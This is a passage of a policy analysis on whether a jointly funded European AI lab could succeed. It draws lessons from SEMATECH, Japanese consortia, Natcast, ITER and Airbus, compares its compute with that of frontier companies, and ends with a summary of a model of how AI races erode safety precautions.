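Open membership does well in the four-firm example partly because lower costs and higher output can't hurt anyone outside the market. A lab that develops dangerous AI models could hurt many people who never buy anything from it. Admitting the fourth firm is worth 16.08 to firms and customers combined. If its entry raised the expected harm to everyone else by more than that, perhaps because of poor security, the lab would be right to exclude it.

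The founders are badly placed to judge how dangerous a fourth firm would be. They gain 3.48 by excluding it even if it is perfectly safe, which gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger. If the firm offers them a fee of 5, they have a reason to understate it.

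## Have research consortia made their members more competitive?

In economic models, a research consortium can be good value or an agreement to do less research, depending on the modeller's assumptions. Real consortia provide a way to check these models. The best documented is SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), which 14 American chip makers founded in 1987 with the US government's help. It probably saved its members money, but it is much harder to establish whether it also rescued the American chip industry, as some of its admirers believe.

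### From making chips to improving machines

In the mid-1980s American companies lost the lead in the chip market to Japanese ones, largely because the American factories were worse. In the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003), Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, reported that American factories got 80–90% of their silicon wafers (the discs that manufacturers cut into chips) through the production line, while Japanese factories got 98% through. He also reported that Japanese factories processed two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment.

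The Department of Defense didn't want to depend on foreign chips, so it agreed to match the companies' contributions, up to $100 million a year. Federal spending totalled about $850 million by the time the subsidy ended in 1996. But the companies were in charge. *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of what later programmes could learn from SEMATECH, describes a board of company representatives with one non-voting member from a defence research agency. The government paid through grants, which left the companies free to change the research plan.

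SEMATECH first planned to run two production lines using memory-chip technology from IBM and AT&T. According to Moore, some members expected to get the next generation of chip technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. SEMATECH spent heavily on the lines and made little progress.

Members were also wary of helping each other. William Spencer, who ran SEMATECH from 1990 to 1997, recalled in the National Academies' *A Lesson About Precompetitive Collaboration* that one company had told its engineer to "listen, don't talk, and lock your file cabinet." MIT Technology Review reported that many companies did not send their best people at first, and that Spencer had to persuade their chief executives to send better ones.

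SEMATECH's managers then shifted most of the money to the companies that supply chip-making machines. Irwin and Klenow (1996) report in *High-tech R&D subsidies* that projects with these suppliers took about $130 million of SEMATECH's $233 million budget in 1991, up from less than $30 million two years earlier.

Members found it easier to cooperate on better machines than on better chips, because they all needed the machines and nobody had to reveal how they designed their own products. The change also fits the economic theory, because chip makers compete with each other but not with their suppliers. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) notes that the suppliers had a seat on SEMATECH's board through their own association.

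Members also compared their factories without revealing much to each other. Each submitted about 50 measures of performance, and SEMATECH circulated them without company names, so that a company could recognise only its own. One member found that it was paying more for electricity than any of the others, and used the figures to get a lower rate.

### A club for large companies

Only American-owned chip makers could join. In 1988 SEMATECH turned away a Japanese-owned company with operations in the United States. (It was Hitachi's American subsidiary according to Irwin and Klenow, and NEC according to Flamm and Wang.)

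Each member paid 1% of its chip revenue, but at least $1 million and at most $15 million a year. The same formula applied to every firm, but it was much harder on small ones, because firms with less than $100 million in chip revenue paid more than 1% and firms with more than $1.5 billion paid less.

| Annual chip sales | Dues | Share of sales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $20 million | $1 million | 5% |
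| $500 million | $5 million | 1% |
| $5 billion | $15 million | 0.3% |

Companies also had to lend people to SEMATECH. Members supplied about 220 of its 400 technical staff, on loans of six months to two and a half years. A large company can spare ten good engineers for that long more easily than a firm with thirty engineers can spare one.

T.J. Rodgers, the chief executive of Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker, called SEMATECH an "exclusive country club". He complained that the large members had for too long not shared its technology with smaller companies. The early rules did favor members. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year, and members had exclusive rights to SEMATECH's know-how for two years.

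These rules discouraged free riding, because a firm that paid nothing had to wait. They also slowed the spread of technology that taxpayers had half paid for. SEMATECH suspended the rule on machines in late 1991 and also gave up the exclusive rights to know-how. Members kept an option to buy new machines, which in practice put them six to nine months ahead of other firms.

That head start may not have been worth $1 million a year to a small firm. Almost no new American companies joined SEMATECH even though the number of chip companies was growing rapidly, which Moore counted among the consortium's disappointments. High dues probably put some of them off, but some may also have stayed out because they could get most of the benefits for free.

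Three founding members also left SEMATECH. LSI Logic and Micron announced their withdrawal in January 1992, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies. That shift had made cooperation easier for most members but less useful to these three.

SEMATECH eventually dropped its American-only rule. It began working with foreign companies in 1995, on machines for a new, larger wafer size. Moore explained that the equipment makers couldn't afford to develop separate generations of machines for the old and new sizes, so chip makers had to switch together. By 1999 SEMATECH had become International SEMATECH, and a few years later five of its 13 members were foreign. The rule had made sense while the government was paying to strengthen American industry, but the companies had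 less reason to keep it once they were paying the whole bill themselves.

### What members got for their money

Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200–300 million through better production, in return for about $17 million a year. Intel was estimating the value of its own decision, so the figure deserves some suspicion.

In *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (1996), Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan took a more systematic approach. They asked members to value a sample of projects that SEMATECH had finished by April 1993, and used the answers to calculate the members' rate of return. They counted the benefit as zero when a company wouldn't name a figure, so the result probably understates the return. But Flamm and Wang point out that members had never consistently tracked these benefits, so the figures they did give were partly guesswork.

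Irwin and Klenow used company accounts to compare six SEMATECH members with 65 other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for lasting differences between companies, each company's age and past research spending, and anything that affected the whole industry in a given year. They estimated that membership reduced a company's research spending, including its SEMATECH dues, by about 1.4 percent of sales, or roughly $300 million in total for the six members in 1991.

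The word "reduced" is a little misleading, because members' research spending rose on average, from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards. Non-members' spending rose more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The estimate means that members spent less than they would have without SEMATECH, assuming they would otherwise have followed the same trend as comparable companies.

Members may have spent less because they stopped duplicating each other's work. If SEMATECH ran a $5 million test that all 14 members would otherwise have run themselves, it saved them $65 million in total. Irwin and Klenow favoured this explanation. It suggests that SEMATECH was efficient but didn't need its subsidy, since companies that can save this much by sharing work have good reason to fund it themselves.

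A less flattering explanation is that members used public money to replace their own, but this could account for only part of the $300 million. The government contributed about $100 million a year, so even if every federal dollar had replaced one of the members' own, their research budgets would have fallen by only about $100 million. If the estimate is right, most of the saving came from elsewhere, probably from less duplication.

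The estimate is shaky. Flamm and Wang reanalysed the data and found that Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results. Irwin and Klenow had also reported one of their main estimates as a fall of about one percentage point, when it should have been about a hundredth of a point. Another estimate, of 1.5 points, held up. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and five more years of data, their results were very imprecise and changed with the choice of companies and methods. They concluded, without much confidence, that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

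They also disagreed that sharing makes a subsidy pointless. Customers get part of the benefit of research, so it can be worth more to society than to the companies that pay for it. And sharing can lead to research that nobody would otherwise have done. Suppose two companies each need $60 million of the same preliminary work before they can start different projects that cost $50 million each. Each may decide that its project isn't worth $110 million. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $80 million in total, and both may go ahead.

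The best evidence that SEMATECH was useful to its members is that they kept paying for it after the subsidy ended, and paid more than before. But a consortium that can eventually do without public money may still need it to get started. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who introduced Moore's talk, thought the companies would probably not have formed SEMATECH without the government, whose involvement made most of them unwilling to be left out.

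Some of the gains may have gone to chip buyers. In a 1996 dissertation that Flamm and Wang summarise, John Horrigan studied how share prices moved after SEMATECH's technical announcements. Members that both made and used chips, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, rose in value, while specialised chip makers such as Intel were hardly affected. One would expect this if competition forced chip makers to pass their savings on to customers. There was also some evidence that non-members benefited.

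### Why the American recovery proves little

American companies had regained the lead in chips by the early 1990s, and SEMATECH got some of the credit. But the dollar had also fallen, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A 1986 trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, Japan had gone into recession, and American companies had moved from memory chips to more profitable microprocessors.

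The timing also casts doubt on how much SEMATECH contributed to the industry's recovery. Irwin and Klenow found that profits began to recover in 1988, when SEMATECH had only just started work and was still pursuing a plan it later abandoned.

The market researcher G. Dan Hutcheson told MIT Technology Review that each generation of smaller chips used to need 30% more research money than the one before. The increase dropped to 12.5% shortly after SEMATECH began. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop, if any, SEMATECH caused, because other things were changing at the same time.

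Comparing members with non-members solves that problem but misses benefits that both groups share equally. If a new machine cuts costs by 5% at every American factory, the comparison shows no effect. This limitation mattered more as SEMATECH concentrated on suppliers that could sell to anyone, because benefits spread across the whole industry would be harder to find in company accounts.

### Which Japanese consortia did best

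Japan provides a larger sample. In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (2002), Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara studied more than a hundred government-sponsored consortia there. They counted members' patents in the technologies each consortium worked on, before, during and after the project.

Consortia did better when members worked on similar enough technology to learn from each other, and when they concentrated on basic research. They did somewhat worse when members sold competing products, though the evidence for this was weaker. These results roughly match what economic models predict. *Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), an earlier paper by the same economists, found that companies that took part in consortia more often also spent more on research and got more patents from it. SEMATECH's members, by contrast, seem to have spent less on research.

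Comparing a company with its own past helps account for the possibility that better companies may join more consortia. However, a company might join a battery consortium because it is about to invest heavily in batteries, in which case its battery patents would have increased without the consortium.

Patents also don't necessarily lead to commercial success. Sakakibara surveyed research managers at participating companies for *Evaluating Government-sponsored R&D Consortia in Japan* (1997), and they rated the projects as only modestly successful. They valued benefits such as researcher training, but did not think the consortia were critical to their companies' competitive position.

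SEMATECH did little basic research. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. The consortium seems to have avoided conflict between rival members by working on machines they bought and did not sell, rather than by keeping to basic research.

On these findings, EFAI's design is promising because it plans to do basic research and its known private partners don't sell the same things. But these partners may have too little research in common to learn much from each other. Ideal partners would do similar research but sell different things, and there may be few such companies.

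### The Fifth Generation project

Large basic research projects can also go wrong. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence. Eight Japanese electronics companies lent researchers to a central institute in Tokyo. The institute bet on logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from facts and rules that people have written, and designed special machines to draw many conclusions at once.

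Japan's Fifth Generation computer project cost about $400 million over a decade. It produced working machines, but ordinary computers had improved so quickly that few people wanted specialised ones, and much of the AI field had lost interest in logic programming. Andrew Pollack of the New York Times reported in *"Fifth Generation" Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992) that the trade ministry was willing to give the software away to anyone, including foreigners.

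SEMATECH made expensive mistakes too. It put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits onto wafers, and GCA closed anyway. But that was one project among many, and SEMATECH had already shown that it could change plans that weren't working. Its members paid half its costs and wanted results they could use. The Japanese government paid most of the cost of the Fifth Generation project, so the companies had less reason to complain.

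Companies should not always decide what to research. They might well have stopped work on neural networks, the approach behind today's AI models, during the long periods when it seemed to be going nowhere. EFAI's interest in what comes after large language models is a similar bet. Funding several competing approaches and moving money between them would be safer than building the whole lab around one.

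### Natcast and the loss of public money

Spencer thought stable funding was one of the main reasons SEMATECH succeeded. The National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a much larger American consortium, shows what can happen without it. In legislation passed in 2021, Congress required the Department of Commerce to set up the NSTC so that companies and government agencies could do chip research together. The Biden administration chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it, and had awarded Natcast $7.4 billion by January 2025. The Department of Commerce called the arrangement a "long-term partnership".

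The agreement lasted seven months. In August 2025, the new Trump administration's Commerce Secretary wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the previous administration had broken federal law by setting up Natcast (Lutnick, 2025). The department treated the agreement as void. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September.

*Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, says that Natcast had registered 200 companies and academic institutions as members before the change. Natcast had also promised $825 million for a shared facility where members could work with the most advanced methods of printing circuits, but that agreement ended with the rest. GAO put the losses from the change at $64.1 million in administrative spending and at least two years of planning time.

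The legal objection may have been valid, since American agencies generally need permission from Congress to create a corporation. But in December 2025 the department also cancelled a $285 million award to a second chip-research institute, which had more than 100 members. Department officials told GAO that this award didn't fit the current administration's priorities. For members, the risk was that a new government would want something else, whatever reason it gave.

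*How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the think tank IFP, warned that if the NSTC's research was too timid, it might not be valuable enough to survive beyond its first five years of public funding. The NSTC ended before that warning could be tested.

The department now plans to run the NSTC itself. NIST, the agency within the department that handles the programme, promises "collaboration between public and private stakeholders" in its *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026). But by May 2026 officials had not yet spoken to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, all of which the charter lists as members.

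Meanwhile, the department has been spending the research money on individual companies, which Zhang (2025) called a "venture-capital approach". GAO counted $900 million in awards to three companies, each of which will give the government shares in return. In October 2026, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026) announced plans to award up to $389 million to four more. Investing in one company doesn't give 200 others access to what it learns, although these companies may do excellent research and taxpayers may profit from the shares.

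SEMATECH survived the loss of its subsidy because its members had paid half the cost from the start and wanted to keep the consortium. Natcast depended on a single government and had barely begun to provide anything that members would pay for. EFAI is in between. It has private money too, and seven European governments are unlikely to change their minds at the same time. But much of its computing will run on public machines, so it would be in trouble if a government that hosts a large one withdrew.

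### What carries over to AI

SEMATECH worked best on things that all its members needed and none of them sold. Its by-laws prohibited it from selling chips. The equivalents in AI might include software for managing thousands of chips, tests of what a model can do, and ways to stop people stealing model weights. A frontier model is much harder for leading AI companies to share, because it is what they sell.

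For a carmaker or a bank, though, the same model is a tool that helps to make something else, much as an etching machine was for Intel. A shared model is therefore more likely to work as SEMATECH's machines did if the consortium's members use AI than if they sell it.

Avoiding duplicated experiments could save even more in AI than it did in chips. But SEMATECH's anonymous comparisons would be difficult to copy. SEMATECH had fourteen member companies, enough to keep each one's figures anonymous, but with only five labs at the frontier, a member could often guess whose numbers it was looking at.

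Delay is a bigger problem. SEMATECH took about three years to settle on work that most of its members wanted, roughly as long as chip makers at the time took to move from one generation of chips to the next. If EFAI starts work in 2027 and takes as long, its five-year commitments will be more than half over, and the models it set out to compete with will be long out of date.

Rodgers's complaint would also be harder for an AI lab to answer. SEMATECH could make its machines available to everyone because a better machine in another firm's factory threatened only that firm's competitors. An AI lab with a dangerous model may have good reasons to keep some firms out, but those firms will find it hard to tell whether they are being excluded for safety or to protect the members' advantage.

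Perhaps the largest difference is that SEMATECH's members were already experienced chip makers, whereas most companies that might join a European lab have never trained a frontier model. SEMATECH helped its members make chips better, and its 1991 budget was about a tenth of what just six of them spent on research that year. A European lab would have to create the ability to train frontier models almost from nothing.

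The closest precedent is probably the government-backed chip projects in Japan in the late 1970s that helped inspire SEMATECH. Flamm and Wang note that people in both Japan and the United States believed these projects had greatly improved Japanese chip makers' technology, although at least one later scholar questioned this belief. Even in that case, the members were large electronics companies that already knew how to make chips.

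## Could a jointly run lab keep pace with the leading private AI companies?

A lab that has never trained a frontier model will learn mostly by running experiments, so how fast it learns depends heavily on its compute. EFAI's planned 100 million GPU hours a year are equivalent to about 11,400 chips running around the clock all year, and the leading companies have far more chips than that.

### How EFAI's compute compares

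Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The table compares Epoch AI's median estimates for five companies at the end of 2025 with EFAI's allotment, assuming EFAI's hours are on H100s.

| | H100-equivalents | Multiple of EFAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EFAI (planned) | 11,400 | 1 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 54 |
| Meta's AI lab | 996,000 | 87 |
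| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 104 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 139 |
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 153 |

OpenAI could use up EFAI's annual compute allotment in less than two and a half days. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving customers, which EFAI won't have at first, but the other half was still 76 times EFAI's allotment.

The gap in computing power will probably widen. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while EFAI's allotment stays the same for five years. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped the equivalent of about 2 million H100s in the AI chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than OpenAI was using in total nine months earlier.

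How much computing EFAI's hours provide also depends on the type of chip. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues from the Centre for Future Generations, listed the chips in Europe's public supercomputers. Finland's largest machine used AMD chips, while Italy's used Nvidia A100s, each of which does about a third of the work of an H100. On A100s, EFAI's hours would be equivalent to about 3,600 H100s. On Nvidia's newer B200s, they would be equivalent to about 28,500, and OpenAI would still have 61 times as much computing power.

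Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations proposed something much bigger in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*. They called for about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, so that a European lab could compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two AI chips, so the lab would have had about 400,000 chips, equivalent to roughly a million H100s. That would have tied it with Meta for fourth place in computing power at the end of 2025.

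EFAI could rent more compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The €800 million from its private partners would buy 80 million extra GPU hours a year for five years at €2 an hour, but this would leave the lab nothing for salaries. Anthropic spends €800 million on compute in little more than a week.

### What EFAI could train

EFAI has enough compute to train a good model. An H100 can in theory do about 1,000 trillion operations a second, and large training runs often achieve around 40% of that. At that rate, EFAI's GPU hours would supply about 140 septillion operations a year (a septillion is 1 followed by 24 zeros). The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates for three models, though the estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

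| | Operations, in septillions |
| --- | --- |
| EFAI, whole year | 140 |
| EFAI, a tenth of the year's compute | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, January 2026) | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 66 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 500 |

The second row is more realistic, because OpenAI seems to have spent only about a tenth of its research compute on final training runs in 2024, and a new lab will need to run many experiments. Even so, a tenth of EFAI's compute is more than twice what Moonshot, a Chinese company, used to train Kimi K2.5. That model scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.

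The calculation assumes that EFAI can use its chips together. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so 2,000 chips in each of six countries are much less useful than 12,000 in one building. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in 2025, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. Half of those would cover EFAI's whole allotment, but many other scientists want to use them too.

### Whether efficiency can make up for fewer chips

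A lab with less compute can try to use it better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether this could make up for a tenfold disadvantage, roughly what some Chinese companies face, and concluded that it probably couldn't. EFAI's disadvantage is several times larger.

Having little compute pushes researchers to take risks on ideas that would save a lot of it. But they also need compute to test those ideas, and some ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help more at a larger scale. Many of the field's most important advances came from companies with the most compute.

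Copying a method takes fewer resources than inventing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that instantly understood a rival's new method might need three months to train a model with it, during which the rival would keep improving.

Companies can also copy EFAI, especially if it publishes its research. If EFAI discovers a better way to train models, OpenAI could apply it with 100 times the compute. Open science may still be worthwhile for Europe, but it makes a lasting lead unlikely.

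The most promising shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it cuts the compute needed for broadly similar abilities several times over. The reduction is limited because small models can't learn everything a larger model can do. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a hard science test, while models distilled from it scored 62.1% with 32 billion parameters and 33.8% with 1.5 billion.

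EFAI would find it hard to distil from OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, because both companies prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models, and a lab backed by seven governments could hardly ignore that. It could distil from open-weight models whose licences allow it, but those already trail the best closed models.

### Pay and hiring

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, according to Epoch AI. If EFAI paid 300 researchers €300,000 each, it would spend €90 million a year, more than half of what its private partners have promised. It could afford this if enough of the private contribution is cash, because governments are supplying the computing time.

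Senior researchers are harder to attract. Juijn and colleagues note that companies such as Google DeepMind have offered top researchers millions of dollars in shares. A non-profit has no shares to offer. OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019, partly to raise more money and give staff a financial stake.

EFAI will also have to compete for staff within Europe. AMI Labs in Paris and Ineffable Intelligence in London each raised more than $1 billion in early funding rounds, somewhat more than EFAI's private partners have committed over five years.

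EFAI can attract researchers by offering them the freedom to publish, which many of them value, and the chance to work with famous colleagues. Reddel and Pataki recommend copying the British and American AI safety institutes, which hired the prominent researchers Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano. But EFAI also wants its research to lead to startups, and the people best placed to found them are the ones it most needs to keep. An engineer who had just trained Europe's best model could easily find investors.

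### ITER and contributions in kind

Even a lab with enough chips and people can fall behind if its members take too long to agree. A well-known example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build it in 2006, expecting it to cost about €5 billion and start up in about 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and in 2024 ITER's managers proposed starting research in 2034.

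ITER's members contribute mostly parts rather than cash. They all wanted their own companies to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so several members often make the same kind of part. Six supplied superconducting cable for one set of magnets. Europe and South Korea both made sections of the steel chamber that will surround the hot fuel.

This arrangement made design changes slow. ITER's central organisation was responsible for the design, but the members' national agencies held the budgets and signed the contracts. For example, if a change would save the project €50 million but cost the South Korean agency €5 million, the central managers couldn't force South Korea to accept the change and had little cash to offer as compensation. The dispute could go to ITER's council, but the council worked largely by consensus.

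An outside review in 2013 criticised ITER's management and its slow decisions. Bernard Bigot, who became director-general in 2015, took the job on condition that he got more authority and a reserve fund to pay for design changes. Construction sped up, but defects in the chamber sections and cracks in cooling pipes later forced long repairs. The first reactor of its kind would probably have been late under any rules, so shared control explains only part of the delay.

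EFAI risks a milder version of the same problem. If Finland offers time on AMD chips and Italy offers time on Nvidia chips, engineers will have to make the lab's software work well on both. A government may also prefer to donate time on a machine it already has, whether or not the lab needs it. One remedy, modeled on ITER's reserve fund, would be to give the lab's director enough cash to rent the right chips when the donated ones don't suit.

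### Airbus and the A380's wiring

Airbus, unlike ITER, succeeded under shared control. By the late 1990s, while still a consortium, it was winning about half of new orders for large airliners. The wings came from Britain, much of the fuselage from Germany and the tail from Spain, and most final assembly took place in France.

The partners in the Airbus consortium sold it their parts at negotiated prices and didn't have to reveal their costs. A partner could therefore make money on its wings even if the aircraft lost money, and nobody could easily tell where to cut costs. Airbus became a single company in 2001 partly to end this arrangement.

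The new company's national sites still kept their own ways of working. When Airbus was building the A380, a giant airliner with about 500 kilometres of wiring, workers in Toulouse found that wiring from Hamburg didn't fit. Engineers at the German and French sites had used different versions of the same design software, and some of the wires were too short. Workers had to fit the wiring in the first 25 or so aircraft largely by hand. Deliveries fell about two years behind, and in 2006 Airbus's parent company expected the delays to cost it €4.8 billion in profit over four years.

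The A380's wiring went wrong five years after the legal merger, so the merger alone hadn't been enough. Airbus fixed the problem by moving the sites to common software and having their engineers work together. In 2007 its parent company also replaced its two chief executives, one French and one German, with one.

It would be a mistake to split an AI lab's work so that each government gets a share, with data in Warsaw, training software in Paris and testing in Munich. Juijn and colleagues recommend a single site for the researchers, with the computers in one to five other places. That would make the lab faster, but six of EFAI's seven founding governments would have to accept that the researchers will work in another country.

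Delays also hurt AI developers more than they hurt aircraft makers. Airlines that wanted an aircraft as big as the A380 had no other supplier, so most of them waited. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 less than nine months after GPT-5. A European model that arrived two years late would compete with systems several generations newer than those its designers had planned for.

### The case for aiming behind the frontier

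A joint lab may not need to match the leaders. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

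If a carmaker pays €1 million a year to have the best current model check its supplier contracts, at this rate it could get the same quality a year later for about €77,000. A lab that supplied year-old performance cheaply would be useful for work like this, where a fixed standard is good enough, but less useful for defending a bank against hackers, who will be using the newest models they can get.

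The 13-fold figure is an average. Prices fall about 75-fold a year just after a new level of performance appears, and about fivefold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Some of the fall may come from companies selling at a loss to win customers.

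These are the costs of running models, so they don't show how much cheaper it has become to train one. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is better evidence of that, since it nearly matched GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. That comparison leaves out Moonshot's experiments and whatever it learned from other companies' models.

Cheap, capable models also weaken the case for building the lab. If open-weight models are only about four months behind the leading private ones, the carmaker can download one for free, and nobody can switch it off. A joint lab that produced a similar model would have spent more than €1 billion to duplicate it.

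Companies may stop giving their models away, and a joint lab could be insurance against that. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but by April 2026 Epoch AI thought Meta was backing away from them, and Alibaba had shown signs of doing the same. The lab would need to keep a team that can train models, even in years when free ones are available, because such a team takes years to build.

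The lab could also specialise. Epoch AI suggests that distillation saves much more compute when a lab wants only narrow abilities. A model for factory sensors or European law might be the best in its field without being close to the frontier in general. But EFAI's members would have to agree on the field, and a retailer and a chip designer may want different ones.

### Models that companies haven't released

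Estimates of how far open models lag usually compare released models, but the leading companies have stronger ones in development. OpenAI published results for its o3 model in December 2024 and released the full model in April 2025. During those months, a lab that seemed four months behind OpenAI's best public model could have been closer to eight months behind its best internal one.

The leading companies may start to keep their strongest models for themselves or selected customers for longer, which would make it harder for others to learn from the outputs. They could also use those models to speed up their own research. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought this benefit was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow within a few years. If it does, the leaders could pull further ahead even if the gap in compute stays the same.

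A carmaker could accept this, because its competitors can't use OpenAI's unreleased models either. It would be a more serious problem for a government that wants to know what the most powerful systems can do.

### What joint AI projects have produced

The best-known joint AI project is probably BigScience, which the company Hugging Face started in 2021. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and the French government provided time on a public supercomputer. In July 2022 they released BLOOM, an open-weight language model with 176 billion parameters that could write in 46 human languages.

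BLOOM showed that a large, loosely organised group could train a big model and document the process in public. But the model was not very competitive, generally performing no better than GPT-3, which OpenAI had released two years earlier. BigScience was also unlucky with its timing. In March 2022, the month training began, DeepMind published research showing that most large models were too big for the amount of data they learned from. BLOOM was one of them, but it was too late to redesign it.

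OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, is closer to EFAI. Twenty European research institutes, companies and computing centres are working on open models that cover all the EU's official languages. They share a budget of only about €37 million over three years. The project's early releases included small models for comparing training data in different languages, which are useful to researchers but weren't meant to compete with GPT-5.

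The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 with more than 50 organisations, is larger and looser. In its first two years it mostly produced shared tools, data and guidance. Its members, like SEMATECH's, found it easier to cooperate on things they use than on the products they sell.

None of these projects had anything like a frontier company's budget, so they can't show that a well-funded joint lab would fail. They do suggest that collaboration alone won't make up for a small budget.

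### Paying labs to compete

Germany, one of EFAI's founders, is also paying for rival labs. *Leapfrogging Our Way to European Sovereignty in AI* (2025), from Germany's breakthrough innovation agency SPRIND, announced a plan to create at least three European frontier labs. The plan begins with a €125 million competition called the Next Frontier AI Challenge.

SPRIND chose ten teams, which started work in July (SPRIND, 2026). Each gets up to €3 million for the first stage, which lasts until February 2027. An expert jury will then pick up to six teams to receive another €8 million each, and later up to three to receive another €15.5 million each. In autumn 2028, SPRIND will help the winners try to raise €1 billion each.

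To qualify, a team needed an approach that promised at least a tenfold improvement in something important, such as energy use or the amount of data a model needs. One team is training a model on the weights of other neural networks instead of on text. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, argues that copying what the leading labs did five years ago would leave Europe "five years behind".

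The competition makes it much easier to stop funding a bad idea. At least four of the ten teams will lose their funding after the first stage, and they have no vote on the decision, whereas in a joint lab the partner whose project is failing may sit on the board. Each team can also make its own decisions quickly, without asking seven governments.

But competing teams may repeat each other's failed experiments, and other firms have no right to the teams' results. SPRIND takes no shares in return for its money, so it won't have a shareholder's vote if an American company offers to buy a winner. The grants are also small for this kind of work. A winner's full €26.5 million would buy about 13 million GPU hours at €2 each, roughly as many as EFAI will get every seven weeks.

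A winner that raised €1 billion could buy 500 million GPU hours, the same amount that EFAI's member countries plan to provide over five years. It would still have far less compute than OpenAI, so neither approach is likely to produce a lab that matches the leaders at what they already do. Both depend on finding a method that needs much less compute.

EFAI could combine the two approaches by giving some of its machine time to competing teams, letting an outside jury decide which ones continue, and requiring them to share their failed experiments with members. Its members then wouldn't have to agree in advance on which method to back.

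## Does bringing rivals into one lab make them more careful?

Competing teams can often move faster than a lab that has to satisfy seven governments, but competition also gives them a reason to skip safety checks. Companies that would otherwise race each other might have less reason to hurry if they worked in one lab. A simple mathematical model supports part of this argument, but the history of American car makers, who worked together on pollution control in the 1950s and 1960s, is less encouraging.

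### How a race makes teams careless

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 100%. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

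The teams may also dislike each other. At full hostility, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. At half hostility, it values a rival's success half as much as its own.

Suppose five fully hostile teams are competing, and none knows any team's ability, including its own. Suppose also that the gap in ability between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If one team then cuts its safety level by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by 0.5 points. Its AI also becomes 1 point more likely to fail, but that matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so the added risk offsets only 0.2 points of the gain.

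When every team is perfectly safe, half a point of extra chance of winning is worth more than 0.2, so every team cuts safety. As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting at 40% safety, where the extra half point is worth exactly 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 60%.

With three teams, each expects to win one time in three, so it has more to lose by being careless. The teams stop at 67%, and the risk falls to 33%. The table applies the model's formulas to other cases.

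| | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five teams, full hostility | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Three teams, full hostility | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Five teams, half hostility | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Three teams, half hostility | 0% | 25% | 32% |

The race is more dangerous when teams know who is ahead, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. If no team knows the order, each chooses its precautions for an average race.

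Having fewer teams usually makes the race safer, but Armstrong and colleagues found an exception. If teams know only their own ability, and ability matters much more than cutting corners, then only weak teams take big risks. A weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one, so adding teams can make the race slightly safer.

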